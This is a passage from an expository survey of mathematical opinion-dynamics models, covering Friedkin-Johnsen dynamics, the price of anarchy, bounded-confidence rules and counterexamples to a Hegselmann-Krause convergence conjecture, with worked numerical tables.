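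A random walk gives the weight of each stubborn agent's opinion in another agent's final opinion. The walk starts at the other agent and repeatedly steps from the current agent to one it listens to, with a probability equal to the influence weight. A stubborn agent's weight is the chance that the walk reaches it before any other stubborn agent. In a line of five agents where the ends are fixed at 0 and 1 and each of the others weighs its two neighbours equally, the middle three settle at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) uses the same idea, treating stubborn agents as a fixed boundary from which opinions spread inwards, much as heat spreads through a rod whose ends are held at fixed temperatures.

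Proskurnikov and Tempo take an example with four agents from Friedkin and Johnsen's work. Agent 3 gives all its weight to itself, and the others listen to everyone. Solving for the final opinions gives:

| Who is attached | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First opinions | −1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Only agent 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Agents 2 and 3, fully | 0.39 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
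| Everyone, in proportion to self-weight | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

Agents 1 and 4 start at opposite extremes. They finish less than 0.02 apart when they have no attachment to their first opinions, and half a point apart when they have some. The last row uses Friedkin and Johnsen's usual assumption that 1 − λᵢ equals the weight agent i gives its own current opinion. With that assumption, researchers only have to estimate one number for each person instead of two, which matters for the laboratory estimates of susceptibility discussed later.

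The model solves Abelson's puzzle only in part. Every final opinion is an average of first opinions, so the model can preserve two camps but cannot drive them further apart than the most extreme first opinions. It also doesn't explain where the first opinions came from. Taylor had earlier placed their origin outside the group, by adding fixed sources such as mass media to Abelson's continuous-time model. Such sources could also negotiate over the positions they send through the network, as the influencers in a later section do.

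*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010) shows that when agents meet in random pairs, stubborn agents with competing opinions keep the others divided and prevent their opinions from settling. For example, an ordinary agent might have two stubborn neighbours, one with opinion 0 and the other with opinion 1. It meets each with equal probability and moves halfway towards the opinion of the one it meets. A meeting with the agent at 0 always leaves it at 0.5 or below, and a meeting with the agent at 1 leaves it at 0.5 or above, so its opinion keeps changing. In the long run its opinion is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. When all agents update together, the same agent settles at 0.5.

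### Averaging as a best response

The Friedkin-Johnsen rule also describes agents who want two incompatible things: to agree with their neighbours and to stay true to their first opinion. Give agent i the cost

λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (1 − λᵢ)(xᵢ − xᵢ(0))²,

where wᵢⱼ is its influence weight on agent j. Because the penalties are squared, the cheapest position, given what the others hold, is a weighted average of the neighbours' opinions and the first opinion. If the agent puts no weight on its own current opinion, this best response is exactly the position that the update rule prescribes.

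An agent with self-weight moves only part of the way to its best response in each round, covering a share 1 − λᵢwᵢᵢ of the distance. In the line network, agent 1's best response at the start is 0.133, but it moves to 0.1, three quarters of the distance. The end point is the same as if agents moved the whole way, since an agent stops moving only once it is at its best response. The limit is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

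The rule leaves open whether agents have changed their minds. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, treat the first opinion as a lasting inner belief and the current one as a compromise with other people. The test of leaving Ann alone with the thermostat supports that reading, because without neighbours a Friedkin-Johnsen agent would return to its first opinion, whereas a DeGroot agent would keep its current one.

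### The price of not compromising enough

Bindel and colleagues ask how much worse the equilibrium is than the best opinions a planner could assign. Social cost here is the sum of all the agents' costs, so it adds up squared gaps rather than distances to one chosen outcome. The price of anarchy is the equilibrium's social cost divided by the lowest possible social cost, a ratio of the same kind as distortion.

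A small example is a line of three agents with first opinions 0, 0.5 and 1. Each agent's penalty is the squared distance between its current opinion and its first opinion, plus the squared gap between its current opinion and that of each neighbour.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3/8 |
| Optimum | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1/3 |

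Agent 1 stops at 0.25 because going further would raise its own cost. It ignores that the gap between the agents also adds to agent 2's cost. A planner minimizing the total cost counts the gap once for each agent, and would move agent 1 to 1/3. The total cost when the agents choose for themselves is 9/8 of the total under the planner. Bindel and colleagues prove that this ratio is never higher in any network whose links are equally strong in both directions, whatever the first opinions.

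The proof splits the first opinions into patterns, as in the analysis of convergence speed. Here a pattern is a list of opinions in which every agent's total gap from its neighbours, weighted by the strength of the links, is the same multiple μ of the agent's own value. At equilibrium the pattern shrinks to 1/(1 + μ) of its original size. The planner, who counts each gap twice, shrinks it to 1/(1 + 2μ). For a pattern of size 1, the costs are

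- at equilibrium: (μ² + 2μ)/(1 + μ)²
- at the optimum: 2μ/(1 + 2μ)

Dividing them and simplifying gives

1 + μ/(2(1 + μ)²).

The fraction is largest at μ = 1, where it equals 1/8. Neither the agents nor the planner moves opinions much when links are very weak, and both bring opinions close to agreement when links are very strong. The agents ignore half the cost of each gap, but this matters only between those extremes. Because the patterns are at right angles, their costs add up, so a mixture can't have a higher ratio than its worst pattern. In the three-agent line, the disagreement is a single pattern with μ = 1, so it reaches the bound.

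The bound still holds if agents attach different weights to their first opinions, if some have no first opinion at all, and if some are news sources that never change their opinions. *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2025) extends it to opinions on several linked topics and replaces the square in the penalty with other powers. The worst ratio is about 1.19 for the power 1.5 and 1.09 for the power 3. It is at least 2/(e ln 2), or about 1.06, for every smooth convex penalty.

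A ratio near 1 is reassuring only if the cost measures the right thing. The cost used here penalizes every move away from a first opinion, even a move from a mistaken opinion to a correct one.

### Why one-way links break the bound

When influence runs one way, an agent may impose penalties on many others without bearing any itself. Suppose 100 agents with first opinion 0 all watch a celebrity with first opinion 1, who watches nobody. Each follower settles at 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.25 for leaving its first opinion and another 0.25 for the remaining gap with the celebrity, so the total is 50. If the celebrity moved to 0, only the celebrity would incur a penalty, and the total would be 1. The ratio of the first total to the second grows without limit as the number of followers increases.

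The pattern argument fails because the equilibrium and the optimum no longer split into the same patterns. The price of anarchy can be large even when no agent has a huge audience. Bindel and colleagues build a tree in which each agent below the root watches only its parent and nobody has more than eight direct followers, and the price of anarchy grows with the cube root of the number of agents. It can also be large with only two agents, if one of them cares very little about its first opinion. That agent has no reason to leave its opinion, although moving would cost it almost nothing and would spare the other agent a large cost.

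Balance restores the bound, at least partly. If all links have the same strength and every agent has as many listeners as agents it listens to, the price of anarchy is at most one more than the largest number of listeners anyone has. In a one-way ring, the ratio approaches 2 as the ring grows. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent-based Modeling* that Chen and co-authors also found a bound for one-way networks in which no agent influences others more than they influence it.

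Adding links can also lower the total cost. If the celebrity starts to watch just one follower, the celebrity settles at 2/3 and the followers at 1/3. The total cost drops from 50 to about 22, which is still more than 20 times the optimum. Bindel and colleagues show that finding the best links to add is computationally hard in general, but when links can be added between any pair, an efficient method gets within a factor of 9/4 of the lowest achievable cost.

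Letting agents choose their neighbours does not reliably lead to a good outcome. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier game in which each agent links to the agents whose current opinions are closest to its own first opinion. The price of anarchy stays below a constant if agents give their first opinion more weight than their neighbours' opinions. If they give it only a tenth as much weight as their neighbours' opinions, the price can reach at least 100, and some of these games have no equilibrium in which every agent picks a definite position.

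### Opinions about limited resources

All the agents so far can hold any opinion at no cost beyond disagreement and inconsistency. Wankhede, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Opinion Dynamics for Utility Maximizing Agents*, consider opinions about how much of a resource to use, such as the most that someone would pay for a product. Agent i privately values the product at pᵢ, sees what others would pay, and has resources rᵢ. Its utility is

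−(wᵢ/2)(xᵢ − pᵢ)² − Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ/2)(xᵢ − xⱼ)² − xᵢ⁴/(4rᵢ).

Here wᵢ is the weight on its own valuation and aᵢⱼ the strength of agent j's influence, which may be negative. The last term penalises large amounts, and more heavily for poorer agents. Opinions move continuously in the direction that raises each agent's utility fastest:

rate of change of xᵢ = wᵢ(pᵢ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) − xᵢ³/rᵢ.

The fourth power keeps opinions bounded in any network, even if some agents push others away. If each agent's weight on its own valuation is more than twice its total hostile weight, all starting positions lead to the same equilibrium.

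Agents with different valuations can now agree exactly, which attached agents in the Friedkin-Johnsen model cannot do. In one simulation, six agents value a product at between 66 and 225, and all settle at 40. Each would pay 40 even on its own. The agent with the valuation of 225, for example, would pay so little because it has the least money and gives its valuation little weight. Wankhede and colleagues prove that a consensus equilibrium exists if and only if all agents would choose the same amount in isolation. Real groups would almost never meet that condition exactly. When they do, and nobody is hostile, the consensus is also socially optimal. The agreed amount is closest to the valuation of the agent with the largest wᵢrᵢ, so wealth can make up for weak conviction.

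Hostile influence can also prevent opinions from settling. Wankhede and colleagues show that two agents' opinions can oscillate only if each agent responds to the other, at least one moves away from the other, and w₁ + w₂ + a₁₂ + a₂₁ is negative. If that sum were zero or positive, any region of possible opinion pairs would shrink over time, which rules out the closed loop that an oscillation would trace.

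In their simulation, agent 1 moves away from agent 2's opinion (a₁₂ ≈ −6.67), while agent 2 moves towards agent 1's (a₂₁ ≈ 3.33). Both privately prefer 0, with weights of 2 and 1.33. If agent 2's pull towards agent 1 is slightly above 10/3, small disagreements die out and both return to 0. Just below that value, agent 2 follows too weakly to damp the movement, and the two circle around 0 indefinitely, at first with a period of about 9.4 time units. The resource penalty keeps the swings from growing without limit. Unlike cycles under DeGroot's rule, this cycle does not depend on simultaneous jumps.

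## Agents who listen only to those close to them

French's derivation of averaging assumed that an opinion pulls harder the further away it is. In bounded-confidence models, by contrast, an agent ignores every opinion that differs from its own by more than a fixed amount, called its confidence radius. The influence weights then depend on the opinions, so the network changes as opinions change. A group can split even though every agent keeps compromising, so these models answer Abelson's puzzle without assuming that agents hold on to their first opinions.

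### Two rules

Two groups of researchers proposed such models independently around 2000. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, all agents move at once, each to the plain average of every opinion within its radius r, including its own:

xᵢ(k+1) = the average of all xⱼ(k) with |xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)| ≤ r.

Suppose five agents hold the opinions 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and each moves to the average of all opinions within r = 0.25 of its own, including its own. Agent 1 hears agent 2 and moves to 0.05. Agent 2 hears agents 1 and 3 and moves to (0 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.133. Agent 3 hears agent 2 but not agent 1, and moves to 0.2. Agents 4 and 5 hear only each other, so both move to 0.8.

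| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.133 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

After one round, agents 1, 2 and 3 are all within 0.15 of one another, so in the second round they all move to the same average, 0.128, and nobody moves again. The cluster ends slightly below the mean of their initial opinions, 0.133, because all three heard agent 2 in the first round, while agents 1 and 3 did not hear each other.

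The Deffuant-Weisbuch rule adds a radius r to the random pairwise averaging used in sensor networks. Two random agents meet, and if their opinions differ by at most r, both move to the midpoint. Otherwise neither changes.

Here chance can decide how many clusters form. The example shows this if the radius is lowered to 0.24, which changes nothing in the table above. If agents 2 and 3 meet before agents 1 and 2 do, they move to 0.2. Agent 1 is still within reach, and the three gradually approach their mean, 0.133. If agents 1 and 2 meet first, they move to 0.05, which is 0.25 from agent 3 and just out of reach, so agent 3 stays at 0.3 forever. The two orders are equally likely, so the five agents are equally likely to end in two clusters or three.

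### How many clusters each rule leaves

*Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) compares the two rules for a very large population whose initial opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Confidence radius | Hegselmann-Krause | Deffuant-Weisbuch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One cluster | One cluster |
| 0.4 | One cluster | One large cluster, two small ones near the extremes |
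| 0.2 | One cluster | Two large clusters and some small ones |

At radii between about 0.19 and 0.27, the same population reaches agreement under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, but its central cluster splits in two under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule. The five-agent example probably shows part of the reason. An agent who averages everyone within reach takes account of both sides at once, but one who meets a single person can move out of reach of somebody on the other side.

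For the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule, the number of large clusters is roughly 1/(2r), rounded down. Researchers counting clusters in simulations used to leave out those with a single member because they looked like accidents. But small clusters also appear in Lorenz's calculation, which has no random meetings. These small clusters get smaller if agents move less than halfway towards each other when they meet.

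The Hegselmann-Krause rule leaves no small clusters of this kind, but shrinking the radius does not steadily produce more clusters. At a radius just below 0.19, the population splits into two large clusters with a tiny one between them. At somewhat smaller radii it reaches consensus again, but very slowly. Lorenz saw runs of up to 21,431 rounds. An earlier calculation, in continuous time, gave a threshold of about 0.22 and showed no return to consensus, perhaps because it stopped too early to catch the last slow movements.

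Small groups can be just as erratic. Kurz (2025), in *Equivalent bounded confidence processes*, calls a start connected if each agent can reach every other through a chain of agents who hear one another. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, up to four agents with a connected start always agree, but five can split. Suppose the radius is 1 and the opinions are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The two agents at 0 pull the agent at 1 down to 0.75, while the agent at 2 stays where it is. The gap between those two is now 1.25, which exceeds the radius, so the chain breaks and the agents settle into two groups, at 0.472 and 2.25.

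For any given set of initial opinions, the process changes at only finitely many values of the radius. With opinions 2, 3, 4 and 5 these values are 1, 13/12, 3/2, 2 and 3, and any two radii between the same two neighbouring values produce the same process. Kurz calculates that if we know the four opinions only to within 0.1, and the radius only to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the agents could end in one, two, three or four clusters. A slightly larger radius can even turn consensus into three clusters. Predicting a real group's clusters from this rule therefore requires very precise measurements, at least if the group is small.

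Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule with equal radii, clusters always end more than one radius apart, since otherwise their members would still hear one another. In simulations where opinions start evenly spread, the distance is usually about 2.2 radii. An intuitive reason is that an agent halfway between two clusters less than two radii apart would hear both and draw them together. *Bounded confidence opinion dynamics* (Bernardo, Altafini and colleagues, 2024) reports a conjecture that the number of clusters is the initial range of opinions divided by 2.2 radii, rounded up. Later tests suggest that this is only an upper limit.

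The spacing between clusters also depends on where the agents start. In one of Kurz's examples, seven agents with radius 1 begin at 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. They end in clusters at 0.472, 2 and 3.528, only 1.53 radii apart. The agent at 2 hears a neighbour on each side in the first round, but the pairs at the two ends pull both neighbours out of its range.

So far any two agents could interact. In a 2017 talk also titled *Opinion dynamics*, the mathematician Peter Hegarty described an exact result for agents on an infinite line who meet only their immediate neighbours. If their first opinions are random and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the Deffuant-Weisbuch threshold is 1/2. Every opinion approaches 1/2 if the confidence radius is above this threshold, but if it is below, the line breaks into blocks, and neighbours in different blocks end at least a radius apart. For the Hegselmann-Krause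 rule on a network, Lorenz reports evidence that the threshold stays near 0.2 only if the average number of links per agent grows with the population, and otherwise rises to about 0.5.

Adding projects lowers the radius needed for consensus when agents are deciding how to divide a fixed budget, but adding issues raises it when the issues are independent. Lorenz attributes this to the share of possible opinions that an agent listens to, which grows as projects are added to a budget and shrinks as independent issues are added.

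### Why equal radii bring the group to a standstill

If all agents follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule with the same radius, their opinions never change order. Suppose agent B's opinion is at least as high as agent A's. The range that B listens to is A's range shifted upwards, so B hears the same agents as A, except that it may miss some of the lowest and hear additional higher ones. Neither difference can bring B's average below A's.

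A gap wider than the radius is permanent. Agents below the gap listen only to one another, so their highest opinion cannot rise, and likewise the lowest opinion above the gap cannot fall.

The opinions also stop moving completely after a finite number of rounds. With equal radii, listening is mutual, and each agent gives everyone it hears a weight of at least 1/n, where n is the number of agents. The result about mutual influence from the section on averaging therefore applies, and the rest takes three steps:

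1. Every opinion converges, and any two agents who hear each other infinitely often converge to the same value.
2. Agents with different limits therefore hear each other only finitely often, and from some round on they never do.
3. Agents with the same limit eventually all come within a radius of one another. They then average exactly the same opinions, so one round later they agree exactly and stay there.

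These agents reach their final opinions exactly, whereas DeGroot's may approach a consensus forever without reaching it. *On the Convergence of an Opinion–Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (Song, Fontan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of the first step. It assumes only that whenever some member of a group hears an outsider, some outsider also hears a member of the group, not that every pair listens to each other.

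We can also show that the agents cannot cycle by giving each state an energy. The energy is the sum, over all pairs of agents, of the squared gap between their opinions, with each squared gap capped at r². In the five-agent example, the energy is 0.528 at the start, 0.409 after one round and 0.375 after two. Bernardo and colleagues give the general rule that each round lowers the energy by at least twice the sum of all agents' squared moves. Once any agent has moved, the energy is lower for good, so the group can never return to an earlier state. The proof works only if all agents have the same radius.

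### How many rounds it takes

Let v be the initial range of opinions. Bernardo and colleagues show that the Hegselmann-Krause process with equal radii stops after at most

2(n − 1 + ⌈2n²v/r⌉)

rounds, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. On a fixed scale with a fixed radius, this grows with the square of the number of agents. If the scale can grow too, n agents in a connected chain can cover a range of up to (n − 1)r, and the bound grows with the cube. Kurz quotes a cubic bound that depends on nothing but the number of agents, 4n(n² + 1).

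These bounds are very generous for small groups. The five-agent example has a limit of 368 rounds by the first formula and needs two. Kurz worked out the longest possible times exactly:

| Agents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most rounds before everyone stops | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

For seven agents, 4n(n² + 1) is 1,400. Kurz computed the exact values using the fact that the averages depend only on who hears whom. There are finitely many possible sequences of networks, and a linear program can test whether any starting opinions produce a given sequence. The table therefore doesn't depend on simulations, which might have missed an unusual start.

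For large groups, the best known lower bound on the maximum convergence time grows with the square of the number of agents. It comes from a "dumbbell", in which a long chain of agents connects two crowds. In a talk, Hegarty relates the dumbbell's evolution to a random walk along the chain, which takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the chain's length to get across. Nobody knows whether the true maximum grows more like the square or the cube of the number of agents.

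Evenly spaced agents finish much sooner. If neighbours start exactly one radius apart, three agents break off from each end every five rounds until at most five remain in the middle, so the process takes about 5n/6 rounds for n agents. Six agents at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with a radius of 0.2 stay connected for four rounds. In the fifth, agent 3 hears agent 1 for the first time and moves down, while agent 4 symmetrically moves up. The gap between them widens from 0.16 to 0.24, which is more than the radius, and the group splits into two clusters that settle at 0.334 and 0.666. With a radius of 0.35, the same six agents would all agree on 0.5.

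### When some agents listen further than others

People probably differ in how distant an opinion they will consider. When agents have different radii, A may listen to B while B ignores A, and several of the results above no longer hold.

When radii differ, opinions can change order. If agent A at 0 has a radius of 1 and hears agents at 0.1 and 1, it moves to 0.367. If the agent at 0.1 has a radius of only 0.05, it stays put and A overtakes it. Opinions may also converge without ever reaching their limits. In an example from Bernardo and colleagues, two agents at 0.1 and 0.5 listen to nobody, while a third starts at 0.15 with a radius of 0.4 and hears both. Its distance from 0.3 shrinks to a third every round but never reaches zero. Even in the limit, it listens to two agents it disagrees with, which cannot happen with equal radii.

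A few open-minded agents can change the result for everyone. Lorenz describes a Deffuant-Weisbuch simulation with 192 agents of radius 0.2 and eight of radius 0.4. The group first forms two large clusters, as it would without the eight, but eventually reaches consensus. Mixing radii of 0.11 and 0.22 can also produce consensus, although both are well below 0.27. The agreed opinion may be far from the initial average, because clusters of open-minded agents drift towards those of closed-minded ones. If a few closed-minded agents start at the two extremes, the open-minded majority may stay in the centre, divide between the extremes or drift together to one of them, depending on its radius.

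In all these cases the opinions still settle. In 2012, Anahita Mirtabatabaei and Francesco Bullo conjectured that they always do under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, whatever the agents' radii and initial opinions. The conjecture covers the models above, where each agent listens to everyone within its radius of confidence, and also models where each agent is heard by everyone within its radius of influence.

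The evidence seemed to support the conjecture. Simulations kept converging, and in 2017 other researchers proved that if all radii are positive, the highest and lowest opinions always stop moving after a finite number of rounds. Only opinions in between could then keep moving. Hegarty's talk listed the conjecture as an open problem, and Bernardo and colleagues still knew of no proof in 2024.

### How the conjecture fell

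The first setback, in October 2026, was to the planned route to a proof. Mirtabatabaei and Bullo had also conjectured that the network of who hears whom eventually stops changing, and that each agent either stops or approaches its limit from one side. *Non-freezing of the proximity digraph and non-pseudostable convergence* (Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin, 2026) gave counterexamples to both. One has seven agents, with agent 4 fixed at 84 and agents 3 and 5 approaching 72 and 96. Agent 3 starts at 69 and moves to 72.5, then 71.92 and so on, switching sides of 72 and getting six times closer each round. Agent 5 mirrors this around 96. Agent 4 hears only agents within a distance of exactly 12, so it hears agents 3 and 5 every second round, forever.

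The opinions in this example do converge, and the example depends on two limits lying exactly at the edge of a radius. Hegarty and colleagues therefore thought that the old approach might still work for almost all first opinions. A couple of weeks later, Etesami and Touri (2026), in *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge*, built on their work and refuted the main conjecture for radii of confidence with six agents whose opinions repeat every ten rounds:

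| Agent | First opinion | Radius | Always hears | Sometimes hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | Itself | – |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.25 | 1, itself | 3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 1, 2, itself, 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 3, itself, 5, 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.861 | 0.25 | Itself, 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.001 | Itself | – |

Agents 1 and 6 never move because no other agent comes within 0.001 of them. The opinions stay symmetric about 0.5, so agent 5's opinion is always 1 minus agent 2's, and agent 4's is 1 minus agent 3's. We therefore need to follow only agents 2 and 3, whose opinions we call g and b.

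Only two links in the left half of the network ever switch on or off. Agent 3 hears agent 5 when the distance between them, 1 − g − b, is at most 0.59, or equivalently when b + g is at least 0.41. Agent 2 hears agent 3 when b − g is at most 0.25.

- If agent 3 hears agent 5, it averages 0, g, b, 1 − b and 1 − g. These add up to 2, so agent 3 moves to 0.4 whatever g and b are. Otherwise it averages the first four and moves to (1 + g)/4.
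- If agent 2 hears agent 3, it moves to (b + g)/3. Otherwise it averages its own opinion with agent 1's and moves to g/2.

| Round | Agent 2 (g) | Agent 3 (b) | Agent 3 hears agent 5 | Agent 2 hears agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 0.400 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.400 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.400 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.400 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.400 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.252 | No | Yes |
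| 6 | 0.086 | 0.251 | No | Yes |
| 7 | 0.112 | 0.271 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 0.128 | 0.278 | No | Yes |
| 9 | 0.135 | 0.282 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.400 | Yes | No |

At first agent 3 stays at 0.4, too far away for agent 2 to hear, and agent 2 moves down towards agent 1. Meanwhile agent 5 moves up towards agent 6, and by round 4 agent 3 can no longer hear it. Without agent 5's influence, agent 3 drops to 0.252, where agent 2 can hear it, and agent 2 starts to rise. Agent 5 then comes down until, in round 9, agent 3 hears it again and returns to 0.4. Agent 2 can no longer hear agent 3, and the cycle repeats.

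The cycle depends on one-way listening, so the mutual-influence theorem does not apply. Agent 3 hears agent 2 in every round, but agent 2 hears agent 3 in only half the rounds, and the agents at the ends influence others without ever listening.

### Why no cycle has period two

Before they found this cycle, Etesami and Touri had been trying to prove convergence. They did prove that opinions cannot alternate between two states, whatever the radii. If opinions did alternate, some agent would make the longest move, of length Δ. We can assume that it goes up from a in the first state to a + Δ in the second, then back down, because otherwise we could reverse the scale. The agent moves to an average of opinions within its radius r of a, so Δ is at most r.

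1. Some agents may be within its hearing in the first state but not in the second. They cannot drop out at the top, because the agent itself moves up by Δ and nobody moves further than that. They must drop out at the bottom, which puts them more than r below a + Δ in the second state. Since they moved by at most Δ, and Δ is at most r, they were below a + Δ in the first state too.
2. By the same reasoning, any agents that it hears only in the second state come in at the top. They were more than r above a in the first state, so they are still above a in the second.
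3. The average of everyone it hears in the first state is a + Δ. Leaving out the agents that later drop out, who are all below this value, cannot lower the average. The agents that it hears in both states therefore average at least a + Δ in the first.
4. The average of everyone it hears in the second state is a. Leaving out the newcomers, who are all above a, cannot raise it. The agents that it hears in both states therefore average at most a in the second.
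5. So the average of these agents falls by at least Δ. But none of them falls by more than Δ, and the agent we chose, which always hears itself and is therefore one of them, rises. This is a contradiction.

The argument works because the second move exactly undoes the first. In a longer cycle, an agent can return in several smaller steps and can start or stop listening to others along the way, as agent 2 does above.

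### Fifty-three agents with different reach

Etesami and Touri's example left the conjecture for radii of influence open. *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics* (Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin, 2026) refuted that too before the end of October. Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin found their new counterexample with Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, which had also found the counterexamples in their earlier paper. Etesami and Touri had used ChatGPT and Claude to refine their own example.

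Searches for a cycle with only a few agents failed, as did many prompts to Claude. The authors then suggested looking for a few clusters of different sizes. With radii of influence, two agents who hold the same opinion are influenced by the same agents, so they agree from then on, and a cluster behaves like a single agent with extra weight. Clusters can split under radii of confidence, because agents who hold the same opinion may have different radii and so diverge again.

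Claude's example has 53 agents in five clusters:

| Cluster | Agents | Radius of influence | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 9 | Fixed at −8.1 |
| C | 32 | 5.3 | Starts near −1.25 |
| V | 4 | 3 | Starts near 1.32 |
| R₁ | 6 | 7.2 | Fixed at 9.9 |
| R₂ | 10 | 9 | Fixed at 9.9 |

Only C and V move. L's influence reaches up to 0.9, so C always hears L and V never does. R₂'s influence reaches down to 0.9, so V always hears R₂ and C never does. V also always hears C. Two links switch on and off, as in the six-agent cycle. V hears R₁ only when V is at 2.7 or above, and C hears V only when they are at most 3 apart.

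For 45 rounds, C and V slowly climb together. V then reaches 2.71, starts to hear the six agents in R₁ and jumps to 3.54 in one round. C is now too far from V to hear it, and sinks towards L. V still hears C and, after one more small step up, follows C down. After 53 rounds V has fallen to 2.67 and no longer hears R₁. In the next round it drops to 1.56, where C can hear it again, and after 55 rounds both are back where they began.

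### Why small changes do not stop the cycles, and how common they may be

A cycle that needed perfectly exact numbers would be a curiosity, since no real group could follow it. The exact starting value for agent 2 in the six-agent cycle is 34576/248589, which looks like just such a case. But suppose that agent 2 starts at any value z between 0.139 and 0.14 instead, with agent 5 at 1 − z. Both switches turn on and off in the same rounds as before, and after ten rounds agent 2 is at

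2161/15552 + z/1024.

An error in its starting position therefore shrinks by a factor of 1,024 each cycle. In the 53-agent example, each cycle shrinks errors along the corresponding line of starting positions to about 8% of their previous size.

The radii do not have to be exact either, because no distance in the cycle equals a radius. The smallest margin is in round 4, when b + g is 0.4087 and the switch is at 0.41. If agents 3 and 4 had a radius of 0.5905 instead of 0.59, the switch would be at 0.4095, and every opinion in the table would stay the same.

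Hegarty and colleagues point out that any starting point close enough to the six-agent one behaves similarly. In their own example, all 53 agents can have slightly different starting opinions and slightly different radii. The agents intended for each cluster hear the same people in the first round, so the five clusters form after one step and then approach a cycle of period 55. This also showed that the old conjectures do not hold even for almost all starting points, at least for radii of confidence.

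If initial opinions and radii are random, the chance of never converging is therefore above zero for any reasonable way of drawing them. Nobody knows how large that chance is, and it will depend on how they are drawn. Years of simulations had suggested that opinions always converge, so the chance is probably small in the settings that researchers usually simulate. But a researcher running a simulation can easily mistake one of these cycles for slow convergence. In the example with 53 agents, two clusters move upwards by less and less each round for the first 40 rounds.

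Hegarty and colleagues also ask how simple an example of non-convergence can be, where "simplest" could mean having the fewest agents, clusters or different radii. In every known example, opinions eventually repeat in a cycle or approach one. It is still an open question whether they can keep moving forever without doing either.

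## Repulsion, biased reading of evidence and median updates

Except for Wankhede and colleagues' model, every rule described so far only averages opinions, so no opinion can move outside the group's initial range. If people end up more extreme than anyone was at the start, something other than averaging must have moved them.

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, prove a related limit. They sum the squared differences in opinion across all links, weighted by the strength of each link. If links are equally strong in both directions, DeGroot's rule never increases this total, even when nearly all links join like-minded people. They call a process polarising only if it raises the total, meaning that connected agents move further apart overall.

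Whether a group has become more divided depends on the measure. Suppose twenty people hold 0.5, ten of them linked to a leader at 0 and ten to a leader at 1, and everyone weights themselves and their neighbours equally. After one round the followers hold 0.25 and 0.75, and the standard deviation of all opinions has risen from 0.15 to 0.24. But the leaders have moved to 0.45 and 0.55, so linked people are closer together than before. All opinions remain within the original range.

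### Friends and foes

One way out of the range is to let some influence weights be negative. Altafini, in *Consensus problems on networks with antagonistic interactions*, gives each link a strength and a sign, positive between friends and negative between foes. The scale runs from against to in favour, with zero as neutral. A friend at 0.4 draws an agent towards 0.4, and a foe at 0.4 draws it towards −0.4:

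rate of change of xᵢ = Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ| × (sign(aᵢⱼ)xⱼ − xᵢ).

The same rule also works in rounds. In this example, three agents all know one another and every link has strength 0.25, so each agent keeps half its weight on its own opinion. In the middle column below, agents 1 and 2 are friends and both are foes of agent 3. In the right-hand column, agents 2 and 3 are also friends, so agents 1 and 3 are the only foes.

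| Round | Two hostile links | One hostile link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.35, 0.2, −0.05 | 0.35, 0.4, 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.238, 0.2, −0.163 | 0.263, 0.3, 0.038 |
| Limit | 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The group splits into opposed camps when two links are hostile, but its members lose their opinions when only one is, because only the first triangle is structurally balanced. A network is structurally balanced if we can divide the agents into two camps, one of them possibly empty, so that all links within a camp are friendly and all links between the camps are hostile. The triangle with two hostile links divides into agents 1 and 2 against agent 3. The triangle with one hostile link can't be divided this way, because agent 2 is friendly with both agents 1 and 3, who are hostile to each other. Harary showed that a network is balanced if and only if every cycle contains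 an even number of hostile links. When every agent is linked to every other, checking the triangles is enough.

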